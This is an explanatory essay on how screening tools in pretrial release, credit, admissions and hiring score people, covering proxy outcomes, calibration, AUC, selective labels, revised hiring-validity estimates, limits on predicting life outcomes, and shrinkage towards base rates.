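# How AI screening tools should express uncertainty about individual people's futures

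## What a screening score says about a person

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or labels people to inform a decision about them. Employers use such tools to choose whom to interview, courts to set the terms of a defendant's release before trial, universities to compare applicants, and lenders to approve and price loans. The classic way to build one is much the same in all four settings. Developers gather records of people from the past, find which recorded facts correlated with a later outcome, and turn those facts into a formula that gives each new person a number. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) found 47 likely examples of this practice in a search of news reports, research papers and modelling contests. They consider the practice illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. Their analysis of the tools can be useful even to people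 who reject that position.

### Four people, from file to decision

The defendant's case is the easiest to follow because the formula is public. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most widely used pretrial tool in the United States, and hundreds of localities in at least 26 states use it, according to Zottola, Desmarais and Chen's *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025). It scores defendants on nine facts about their age, current charge and record, without an interview. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for each fact.

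Suppose the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used to score a 21-year-old man with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. On the scale for new arrests, he gets 7 out of a possible 13 points: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. On the scale for missing court, he gets 4 out of 7. A second table converts each total into a score from 1 to 6, and a separate count produces a yes-or-no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that helps courts run the tool, publishes the tables in *How the PSA Works*.

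Suppose he scores 5 for arrest and 4 for missing court, with no flag. The court then needs a policy that turns scores into release terms. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a grid from a Californian court, puts him at Level 2, "Moderate", which means reminders of court dates, check-ins by phone, and whatever conditions suit his case. The judge can depart from the grid. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges typically also know the facts of the case and the defendant's housing, work and family ties, none of which is used in the score.

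The borrower's score is calculated from a credit file. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, explains the method in *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. Its modellers take two snapshots of the same person's file, 24 months apart, using the earlier one for the inputs and the later one only to classify the person as a good or bad payer. Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a FICO score built on its own data, describes the result as an indicator of how likely someone is to fall more than 90 days behind in the next 24 months. The score can affect whether the lender approves the loan and, FICO notes, the loan's terms and interest rate.

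Applicants to American universities submit a test score and school grades. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, linked both to college performance for more than 223,000 students at 171 four-year colleges. A college can use its own records to fit the same relation and predict each applicant's first-year grade average. An admissions officer then weighs that prediction against essays and whatever else the college values.

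In hiring, the meaning of a score is less clear. Eightfold makes hiring software that Microsoft and PayPal use, according to Fortune (2026). Its model takes a résumé and a job description and returns a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps (Eightfold, 2025). The score rates how well a person matches a particular job, so the same person can get different scores for different jobs, and the employer can view candidates as a ranked list. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes an audit of more than 29 million such assessments over two years. In another Eightfold product, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, marks the transcript of an automated interview against a list of criteria. Eightfold states that hiring managers see only the average mark, not the marks for each criterion.

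How employers use the ranking is in dispute. Eightfold stresses that recruiters can open applications in any order and hire anyone they like. Two job seekers allege in a 2026 class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before a human looks at them. Both claims can be true, because a recruiter who is free to read all 800 applications will not necessarily do so.

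### The outcome on record

A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but court records don't capture that, so the PSA predicts arrest instead. Screening tools in every setting make this kind of substitution. Wang and colleagues call what the decision-maker cares about the "construct" and the data that stands in for it the "target variable", and they argue that some gap between the two is almost unavoidable.

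When arrest is the measure of failure, a defendant who commits a burglary unnoticed counts as a success, and one whom the police arrest by mistake counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues warn that where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest data will systematically overstate Black defendants' risk. The definition of arrest also varies, so the same behaviour can count as a failure in one county and a success in another. APPR counts a citation or summons as a new arrest, but Zottola and colleagues explain that staff in Pennington County record a new arrest only when the person ends up at the jail.

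For a borrower, the stand-in is a payment that is late by a set number of days within a set period. Someone who keeps up for two years and stops paying in month 25 falls outside Equifax's 24-month window. Other modellers define default as being 60 days late within 36 months. Neither choice is wrong, but "30% risk of default" means something different under each.

The student's score predicts first-year grades, which are close to what a college cares about. But average college grades rose after the pandemic, according to the College Board's *Relationship Between SAT Scores and Postsecondary STEM Success*, so a predicted average of 3.2 does not mean the same thing from one cohort to another.

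Job performance is the hardest of the four to measure. Employers usually rely on a supervisor's rating or on something they can count. Wang and colleagues mention sales figures, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. Supervisors do not agree very closely with one another. For non-managerial jobs, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the reliability of one supervisor's rating, judged against another's, at .68, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

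Many hiring tools estimate how a human rater would judge an applicant, or how closely a résumé matches a job description, rather than how the person will do in the job. HireVue (2022), which sells automated interviews, trained its scoring on more than 125,000 ratings that its own interviewers gave to some 30,000 past answers, so its model predicts how a trained rater would mark an answer. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes tools that learn from outcomes from tools that learn to imitate human judgement, such as automated essay graders. HireVue's interview score is of the second kind. *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026), from the payroll company ADP, describes a tool that compares the text of a résumé with the text of a job description and reports how close they are. The *Kistler* complaint describes Eightfold's 0-to-5 scale as a ranking by "likelihood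 of success", while Eightfold's own page speaks of a "predicted degree of match". If Eightfold's description is right, a score of 4.5 can't be read as a 90% probability.

Outcomes are also known only for people whom somebody hired, released, admitted or lent to, a problem researchers call selective labels. FICO looked at people whose files held only debts in collection or adverse public records, and no earlier credit account. Only 18.8% of them built up enough repayment history over the next 24 months for FICO to classify them. Those people had probably shown a lender a good income or put down a deposit, so FICO declined to treat them as a guide to the other 81.2%. The Pennington County study started with 20,326 cases but could use only 4,570, partly because it dropped everyone whom a judge held or assigned bail. A College Board study of grades through the fourth year had to leave out students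 who left college before then.

### Rank, score, probability, label

Decision-makers receive these predictions in four forms, and each form drops something.

A rank gives a person's place among others. HireVue, for example, explains that a percentile of 75% means the interview scored higher than 75% of interviews. A rank doesn't show how qualified or how risky the person is. The top applicant in a weak field gets the same rank as the top applicant in a strong one, and a defendant can be at the 85th percentile whether re-arrest is rare or common in that place. The State of Oregon has a tool that shows both a rank and a likelihood for people with felony convictions. One screen might place a person above 85% of comparable offenders, while another estimates the likelihood of a new felony conviction within three years. A hurried reader could easily mistake the 85% for that likelihood.

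A score, such as the PSA's 1 to 6 or a credit score of 700, ranks people but doesn't state how likely an outcome is. To estimate that, somebody has to look up what happened to people with the same score. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* reports that people who scored 1 had a success rate of roughly 90% where researchers built and tested the PSA, but that a county adopting the tool does not know its own rate until it has collected data.

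A probability has a unit and is the most informative of the four. But "45% chance of arrest" still omits which people the figure is based on, what counts as an arrest, what period it covers, and how strongly the data support 45% rather than 35%.

Labels lose the most information. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* (2026) describes grades from A to D for how well reported qualifications match a job's requirements. ADP's ratings run from "excellent match" to "low match", and HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) assigns results from 0 to 33% to a low tier. A person at 32% then looks the same as a person at 2%, but may look like a different sort of candidate from someone at 34%. The word used as a label also adds meaning that isn't in the data. On the Calaveras grid, a defendant with a 3 for court and a 6 for arrest is placed in the level called "High",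 and the percentages printed beside those scores are an 81% chance of appearing and a 47% chance of staying arrest-free.

A risk label can also obscure policy choices. APPR (2022) requires courts to report the two PSA scores and the violence flag separately. New Orleans has a matrix that combines all three into a single risk level from I to V. The flag raises a defendant's level by one, and Level V carries a recommendation for a detention hearing. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises against both features. A judge cannot tell from "Risk Level V" how much of the rating comes from the defendant's record and how much from the city's choice of rule.

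### Ranking people well and getting the percentages right

Four terms describe how good such a number is. The base rate is the share of a stated group who have the outcome. In the Pennington County sample, the base rate for re-arrest was 37%, which is the estimate one would give for a defendant there before knowing anything else about him.

The validity coefficient, the usual measure in hiring, is the correlation between a score and a later outcome, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). It depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. HireVue reports coefficients of .55 to .74 between its interview scores and trained evaluators' ratings, but .25 to .49 with job-related outcomes. These are the company's own figures, and they indicate how much is lost when ratings stand in for job outcomes, since the software reproduces the ratings considerably better than it predicts the outcomes.

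For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers mostly use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Zottola and colleagues follow the conventions of their field in calling an AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 good and anything higher excellent.

A tool is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the people given a 30% chance, about 30% should have the outcome. A tool can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated, as an invented example with 100 people shows.

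| Band | People | Chance the tool states | People who have the outcome | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 20% | 2 | 5% |
| Middle | 40 | 50% | 8 | 20% |
| High | 20 | 80% | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 44% on average | 20 | 20% |

The bands are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.76 (counting ties as half), which counts as "excellent". But the tool predicts 44 outcomes and only 20 occur. Half of the people it gives an 80% chance never have the outcome. Replacing the stated chances with 5%, 20% and 50% would make the calibration perfect without changing the AUC, because the AUC depends only on order. Conversely, a tool that gives all 100 people a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group but cannot tell any two of them apart.

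The same score can correspond to different arrest rates in different counties. The Calaveras grid lists 85% as "Likely Arrest Free" at an arrest score of 2 and 78% at a score of 3. Among Pennington County defendants with those scores, 75% and 69% stayed arrest-free. The lower score goes with the higher rate in both counties, but a Pennington judge using the Calaveras grid would be too optimistic by nine or ten percentage points. At a score of 6, the judge would be too pessimistic by three points (47% against 50%). The comparison is rough because the Pennington sample includes only people who were released on a promise to return and whose cases had closed. Still, judges could be misled in this way, because APPR's template for the grid comes filled in with national rates, which a county can replace once it has its own. Wang and colleagues cite a far worse mismatch in places where violent re-offending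 is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the PSA. Cut-offs set on the original data lead courts there to detain too many people.

A score can also be calibrated overall but not for a subgroup, so researchers check each group separately. The Overdeck Family Foundation reports that Friedman and colleagues studied admissions at highly selective colleges and found that students from different backgrounds with the same test score went on to similar average results.

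### One person

Suppose the 21-year-old's judge has a well-calibrated local estimate that people with his scores have a 45% chance of a new arrest. Outcome uncertainty is doubt about whether he will be arrested again, which remains even if 45% is exactly right. Estimation uncertainty is doubt about the 45% itself, because it comes from a finite number of past cases. Model uncertainty is also doubt about the 45%, but it arises because a different developer, making equally defensible choices, could have built a tool that gives the same man 35% or 55%.

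All of this typically appears on the judge's sheet as just a 5 or the word "Moderate". The nine facts show how people with similar files behaved, not what this man intends, and he may fully intend to stay out of trouble and turn up in court. Information about a group is often better than a hunch, but the judge has to decide about him. What should the people who build and run these tools tell the judge about him?

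## How accurately people's outcomes can be predicted

What the judge should hear about the 21-year-old depends on how accurate such predictions are. In hiring, criminal justice, admissions and credit, screening tools do better than guessing but fall far short of certainty. Psychologists report correlations and criminologists report AUCs, but the two can be roughly compared by estimating how often, in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher score goes on to do better. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a validity coefficient r implies a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. That is 56% for a coefficient of .2, 63% for .4 and 70% for .6. An AUC measures nearly the same thing for yes-or-no outcomes.

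### Hiring

For more than twenty years, the standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It reported high correlations with job performance for work samples, tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of these correlations were too high, typically by .10 to .20. In their revised estimates, structured interviews had the highest correlation with job performance.

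A statistical problem called range restriction can make a test look less predictive than it is. Suppose a company tests 500 applicants, hires the 50 with the highest scores, and two years later correlates those scores with job performance. Because the 50 scores hardly differ, the test looks nearly useless even if it would have predicted performance quite well across all 500. Researchers therefore scale the correlation up, using the ratio between the spread of scores among applicants and the spread among those hired.

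This correction is reasonable when the ratio is right. But few studies report the ratio, and those that do are mostly "predictive" studies, which test applicants and later measure how well those hired do the job. About 80% of the studies behind the published averages are "concurrent" studies, which test people who already work for the company and were hired some other way, so the range of their scores has usually not narrowed much. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier researchers took the large correction from the predictive studies and applied it to all the studies.

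| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Spread between settings (standard deviation) | Low-end value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| Test of general mental ability | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

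Structured interviews have an average correlation of .42 with job performance, and the correlation should be above .18 in about nine settings in ten. An employer who uses one could plausibly get only .18, and would then pick the better of two applicants about 56% of the time instead of 64%. Unstructured interviews average .19, and in some workplaces they probably predict nothing.

Even the revised figures are higher than the correlations an employer would see, because they are corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. They estimate how well a method predicts performance measured without error. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of .68, a corrected correlation of .42 corresponds to a correlation of about .35 with the ratings themselves.

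Other psychologists think the revision went too far. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected whatever the method. They point out that range restriction differs by type of test. The spread of scores among employees is around 90% of the spread among applicants for personality measures, but nearer 70% for cognitive tests. They also cite older large reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies gave similar validities, which is evidence against the idea that only predictive studies have serious range restriction. Restriction may also have occurred in studies that didn't estimate it.

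The simplest textbook correction raises a coefficient of .31 to about .34 if employees' scores are 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, and to about .42 if they are 70% as spread out. The dispute therefore matters a good deal for cognitive tests and not much for personality measures. Sackett and colleagues prefer to make no correction without a sound basis for one, while Oh and colleagues would estimate the applicants' spread from national test norms, reduced by about 10%. Concurrent studies can't resolve the dispute because they include no applicants.

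Both sides think hiring tests have some value. Employers usually combine several methods, so Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of one to five common ones. The average was .51 with the old figures and .47 with the new. Practitioners who had never managed to reproduce the large old values in their own companies told the researchers they were relieved to see the new ones.

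Résumés, the most common screening document, do much worse. *Resumes for Selection* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later job performance and turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. The validities were around .04 to .07, and giving the raters a structured method didn't help. The samples were small, and even the larger one is compatible with a true validity near .2. Still, anyone selling a tool that imitates recruiters' judgement of résumés should have to show that this judgement predicts applicants' outcomes well enough to be useful.

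### AI interviews

All of that evidence concerns older methods. For AI there are now some large experiments, though they measure something other than a tool's validity.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), took place in the Philippines, where a recruitment firm was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs. The firm randomly assigned some 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test. Job offers went to 8.70% of applicants who got a human interviewer and 9.73% of those who got the AI, a relative increase of 12%. The share who started work was 18% higher with the AI, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

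These gains are real, but most of the increase in retention comes from the extra offers. If 12% more people get offers and 17% more are still employed after a month, retention per offer rose by only 4 or 5%. Among applicants who had accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. So the recruiters chose slightly better, or at least no worse, while hiring more people. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the experiment ended.

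The trial shows that an AI can collect useful information from large numbers of applicants, but the AI gave no score, so the trial doesn't show how well an AI's score predicts anything.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied an AI system that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each skill on a four-point scale and gives an overall score from 0 to 100. In their first experiment, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomized whether recruiters saw the report. A hiring manager who didn't know which group a candidate came from then interviewed everyone on the recruiters' shortlists. Candidates chosen with the report passed this interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those chosen from résumés and a résumé score. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a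 standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 point to 34. A second experiment, inside a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants, found a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, which doesn't quite rule out zero effect.

The same team used records of 4,372 earlier candidates to predict who would pass the final human interview. Adding the AI's report to the usual information raised the AUC from .62 to .79 for junior roles and from .78 to .86 for other roles.

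The AUC of .79 is for predicting who passes another interview. An AUC that high would be remarkable for predicting job performance. A candidate who speaks fluently and has rehearsed the standard questions will tend to pass both interviews, whether or not they can do the job. Suppose the AI's score correlates .5 with the hiring manager's verdict, and the verdict correlates .42 with later performance. If the score reflects nothing about the job beyond what the verdict does, it will correlate with performance at .5 × .42, or .21. The correlation might be higher if the score reflects something the manager misses, but interview results alone can't show whether it does.

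Aka and colleagues, two of whom work at the company that makes the AI interviewer, acknowledge that they have no data on performance or retention after hiring. They checked LinkedIn five months later to see who had a new job, though this doesn't measure how well people do their jobs. Of the candidates who finished the interview, 23% of those who passed and 21% of those who failed had a new job, compared with 16% of candidates who never completed it. The researchers think finishing the interview mostly shows how keen someone is to find work.

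### Arrest

Criminal justice has far more validation studies, but their results are disappointing. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 common tools, covering almost 600,000 people. They concentrated on the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no author who had helped develop the tool, because small studies and developers' own studies tended to give better results. AUCs in those 16 studies ranged from .57 to .75. The best tool, which US federal probation officers use, had a pooled AUC of .73, and all the others had .66 or below. The reviewers judged 14 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias.

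If one defendant goes on to reoffend and another doesn't, a tool with an AUC of .66 gives the higher score to the one who doesn't reoffend about a third of the time. Researchers in the field would usually call that AUC good, but Fazel and colleagues refused to use such labels, because researchers define them differently and the right definition depends on what a court does with the score.

What bothers me less than it should bother a court is the AUC itself; the missing calibration figures are worse.

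Only two of the 36 studies compared the number of people predicted to reoffend with the number who did, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 actual ones. In the other, it predicted 130, with a wide margin of error. Judges therefore have little reason to trust the percentages such a tool gives.

The PSA, the nine-fact tool that scored the 21-year-old, performs about as well as the rest. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) lists earlier AUCs of .67 to .70 in Kentucky. A 2021 study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found AUCs of .64 for both missing court and new criminal activity, and .57 for violence. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) tested the tool again on 22,387 felony cases and found AUCs of .58 to .69.

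The 2025 report covers 10,872 felony cases in two other New Mexico districts. Among people with the lowest score for new criminal activity, 92% had no new arrest or charge before their case closed. Even among those with the highest score, about 60% had none. The chance of a new arrest or charge therefore rose about fivefold between the lowest and highest scores. The success rate for court appearance fell from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest. Predictions of violence were weaker, and Severson and colleagues recommend giving judges more information about uncertainty, particularly for that outcome.

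### Grades and repayment

University grades are more predictable. In the College Board's study of 223,000 students at 171 colleges, first-year college grades correlated .53 with high-school grades and .51 with SAT scores. Combined, the two predictors correlated .61 with first-year grades, after a correction for range restriction. By the conversion above, that would put two students in the right order about 71% of the time. The College Board has an interest in a high figure because it sells the SAT, but there are good reasons to expect one. The prediction is for only a year ahead, and it uses old grades and tests to predict new grades, which average many separate pieces of work.

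Credit scores are about as accurate as the better criminal justice tools. Tobias Berg and colleagues, in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), studied customers of a German online shop who had agreed to pay after delivery. A credit bureau's score predicted who would default with an AUC of .68. Simple data such as the customer's device and email provider predicted default about as well, and combining these data with the score raised the AUC to .74. Results for a shop's unpaid invoices may not apply to mortgages.

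An average also hides the fact that a credit score is more informative about some people than others. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that widely used American scores are noisier for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause is thin credit files, which contain few past loans to learn from, and a better formula doesn't fix that. Reliable and unreliable payers with thin files look alike, so lenders turn down more of the reliable ones. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates between these borrowers and others. A lender can therefore know much less about one applicant than about another with the same score.

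### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels affect every figure so far, because no one can check how the people turned away would have done. In Pierce County, Washington, 36% of the people booked into jail stayed there, and APPR reports that people with higher PSA scores were more likely to stay. The New Mexico researchers also had to leave out anyone who remained in custody throughout the case.

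Suppose 100 defendants have the highest risk score, and 50 of them would be arrested if all 100 were released. The judge detains 40, partly because of things the score leaves out, such as threats to a witness, and 28 of those 40 would have been arrested. The police arrest 22 of the 60 people she releases, or 37%. A researcher who sees only those 60 will report a risk of 37% for this score, although the risk for the whole group is 50%. If the judge had chosen at random, the researcher's figure would probably have been close to 50%.

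The size of the error depends on how good the judge's private information was, and the data don't contain that information. The standard correction for range restriction can't fix this because it assumes that scores relate to outcomes the same way for people turned away as for people let through. That assumption fails when the decision-maker knew something the researcher doesn't.

A tool usually looks worse at ranking people than it is, because the people with the most extreme scores drop out of the comparison. In university admissions, a selective college that takes a student with low test scores has normally seen some other strength, so its low scorers are abler than most low-scoring applicants. Test scores then seem to matter less than they would among all applicants. These distortions can make a tool look better or worse than it is, and a published AUC of .65 might be .60 or .70 for everyone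 the tool scores.

### Why the predictions aren't better

The Fragile Families study mostly avoids this problem, because no judge or lender decided whose outcomes would enter the data. It followed thousands of American children born around 2000, using surveys, tests and home visits from birth to age 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports a contest based on this data. Researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the time the child was nine, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half, including the child's grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The organizers withheld those outcomes so nobody could tune a model to them.

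"Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration" scored 160 teams' predictions of six life outcomes by R², where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables that an expert had picked in advance did almost as well.

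An R² of .2 shrinks the typical error by about 11%, and an R² of .05 shrinks it by less than 3%. Among the yes-or-no outcomes, layoff has a base rate of 21% and eviction 6%, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which warns that such differences make the R² values hard to compare. If a calibrated model has an R² of .05, its predictions will typically be about 9 percentage points above or below 21% for layoff, and about 5 points above or below 6% for eviction. Those differences might help a charity decide whom to contact first, but they are of very little use for predicting whether a particular family will lose its home.

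The figure for grades looks less dismal when compared with hiring research. The average structured interview has a validity of .42, which is an R² of about .18. The best Fragile Families model for grades is about equally informative, though psychologists and sociologists describe this level of accuracy in very different tones.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the organizers' six outcomes were unusually difficult by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was .03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was only .01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of .53 for household income and .62 for the child's height.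 Outcomes that combined several survey questions had a median of .06, against .02 for single questions, probably because one-off accidents cancel out. This matters to developers who can choose the outcome, since a year of sales figures will be easier to predict than one month's.

Why does so much information about a family yield so little? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error into two parts. Write X for the facts that a model uses, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Then:

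average squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

The variance term is irreducible error, which exists because people with identical facts still end up with different outcomes. The remaining term is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with those facts.

Suppose exactly 45% of defendants who share the 21-year-old's nine PSA facts would be arrested. The best possible prediction from those facts is 45%, and its average squared error is .45 × .55, or about .25. A badly fitted tool that predicts 35% adds (.45 − .35)², or .01. Fixing the tool is worth doing because ten points could change his release terms, but it would remove only about 4% of the total error.

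The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out where irreducible error comes from, choosing many whose child's grades were far from the best model's predictions. Some causes arose after the last survey the model could use. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in the term being predicted, because he was attending online school from the basement and playing video games there. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. In other cases, the survey had missed something or measured it too crudely. A girl who said she was "not very close" to her mother was living with fights and visits from the police, which no answer on the form could express.

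The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. Adding hundreds of questions lowers irreducible error but tends to raise learning error, because a model with more facts about each person needs more people to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

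Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that prediction error should be called "irreducible" only if it comes from true randomness, which no amount of knowledge could remove. Error that no model can remove with today's variables may disappear with new variables or better measurement of the existing ones. They also argue that nobody can know how much error is truly random. This means nobody can say how close current tools are to the highest possible accuracy.

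Yan and Rahal are right about the ceiling, though their disagreement with Lundberg and colleagues is partly about wording. Lundberg and colleagues also say that irreducible error falls if the task changes, and new variables change the task. Cantrell and colleagues describe an example of the gain Yan and Rahal have in mind. In a 2026 comparison of ways to predict births and adoptions, a small survey that asked people whether they intended to have children gave more accurate predictions than a huge government register. For pretrial release, the equivalent might be knowing whether a defendant has a lift to court.

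Newer AI could lower the learning error, or use information that older models couldn't. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey, written out as lists of dated events. Given a person's life up to a random point, the model had to predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. It got both right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the best conventional method. Most of that gain came from predicting the timing, since on the type of event alone the model scored 61.6% against 58.2%. Some of the events are also almost automatic, such as leaving military service after joining it, so the result can't be compared with the Fragile Families figures.

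The model in that experiment has 24 billion parameters and was well behind the strongest systems of 2026. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and left newer ones for later work. Neither result puts a limit on what a frontier model could predict from a detailed file on a person's life. The PSA, however, is limited by the information it uses. A frontier model that saw only the same nine facts could at best learn the true arrest rate among people who share them, and its estimate for the 21-year-old would still be 45%. To do better, it would need more information about him, such as his messages, and a court would have to decide whether to let a machine read them.

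## How far a prediction should move towards the base rate

When the evidence about a person is weak, a prediction should stay close to the average for the group the person comes from. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average shrinkage. It is strong in hiring, where the best estimate for a candidate who interviews brilliantly is that they will be a fairly good employee. For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as job performance or grades, a short calculation gives the right amount of shrinkage.

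### From a score to a prediction

Measure both the score and the outcome in standard units, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below average. Suppose the prediction is the score x multiplied by some number b, and r is the validity coefficient. The average squared error is then

average of (y − bx)² = 1 − 2br + b²

which is smallest when b equals r. So the best linear prediction is the validity coefficient times the score. Putting b = r back into the formula leaves an error of 1 − r², which means that actual outcomes scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). With a validity of 0, everyone gets the average as their prediction. With a validity of 1, the prediction is the score itself.

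Suppose an applicant scores at the 95th percentile in a structured interview, and the interview has the average validity that Sackett and colleagues estimated, .42. Her score is 1.64 standard deviations above average, so her predicted performance is .42 × 1.64, or .69 standard deviations above average, which is near the 76th percentile. The spread around that prediction is √(1 − .42²), or .91 standard deviations, only 9% narrower than it would be without the interview. If scores and performance follow bell curves, an 80% interval for her performance runs from about the 32nd percentile to the 97th, and she has a 22% chance of doing worse than the average applicant.

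The same calculation for a person at the 95th percentile on other measures gives:

| Basis of the prediction | Validity | Predicted percentile | 80% interval | Chance of a below-average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview, for job performance | .19 | 62nd | 17th to 94th | 38% |
| Structured interview, for one supervisor's rating | .35 | 72nd | 27th to 96th | 27% |
| Structured interview, for job performance | .42 | 76th | 32nd to 97th | 22% |
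| School grades and SAT, for first-year college grades | .61 | 84th | 50th to 98th | 10% |

If every applicant takes the same interview, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, but it does show how weakly the ranking predicts who will perform better. An applicant who scores at the 85th percentile in the interview has a predicted performance near the 67th percentile, and the applicant who scores at the 95th would outperform them only about 58% of the time.

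Moving predictions towards the base rate can change the order of candidates when the evidence about them differs in quality. Suppose one candidate scores at the 90th percentile in a structured interview and another scores at the 95th in an unstructured chat. Their predicted percentiles are about the 70th and the 62nd, so the employer should prefer the candidate with the lower raw score. Software that ranks candidates by their raw percentiles would put the other candidate first.

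### Which validity coefficient to use

The table gives two figures for the same interview, .42 and .35. Only the .42 is corrected for errors in supervisors' ratings, which makes it what Oswald and Converse call an operational validity. An employer who wants to know how well the applicant will actually work should use .42, but a developer who plans to check the tool against next year's ratings should use .35, because .42 would make the tool look overconfident.

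*Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh, 2024) defends using the corrected figure to judge a hiring method. That seems fair, since an interview shouldn't look worse because supervisors rate carelessly. But this is a poor reason to promise a manager more accuracy than she will see in her own records.

Psychologists can also estimate what the correlation would be if the test itself were perfectly reliable, but the employer has only the applicant's imperfect score. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* warns against using a correlation corrected in this way to predict one variable from another.

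A validity measured among people already hired needs correcting for range restriction before it is used to make predictions about applicants. An employer with enough records of its own can often avoid this correction by fitting the line in raw units, such as rating points per interview point. If the employer chose people purely on the interview score, and the relation is a straight line, the slope is the same among those hired as among all applicants. If recruiters also relied on information that was never recorded, selective labels distort the slope as well.

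Sometimes nobody is predicting an outcome, and the question is only what a person's score would be on a perfectly reliable version of the same test. The psychologist Truman Kelley gave the standard answer:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

With a reliability of .70 and a group average of 50, an applicant who scored 80 gets an estimate of 71. Multiplying by the validity coefficient as well would wrongly lower the estimate a second time for the same errors, because a validity coefficient computed from real scores already reflects their unreliability.

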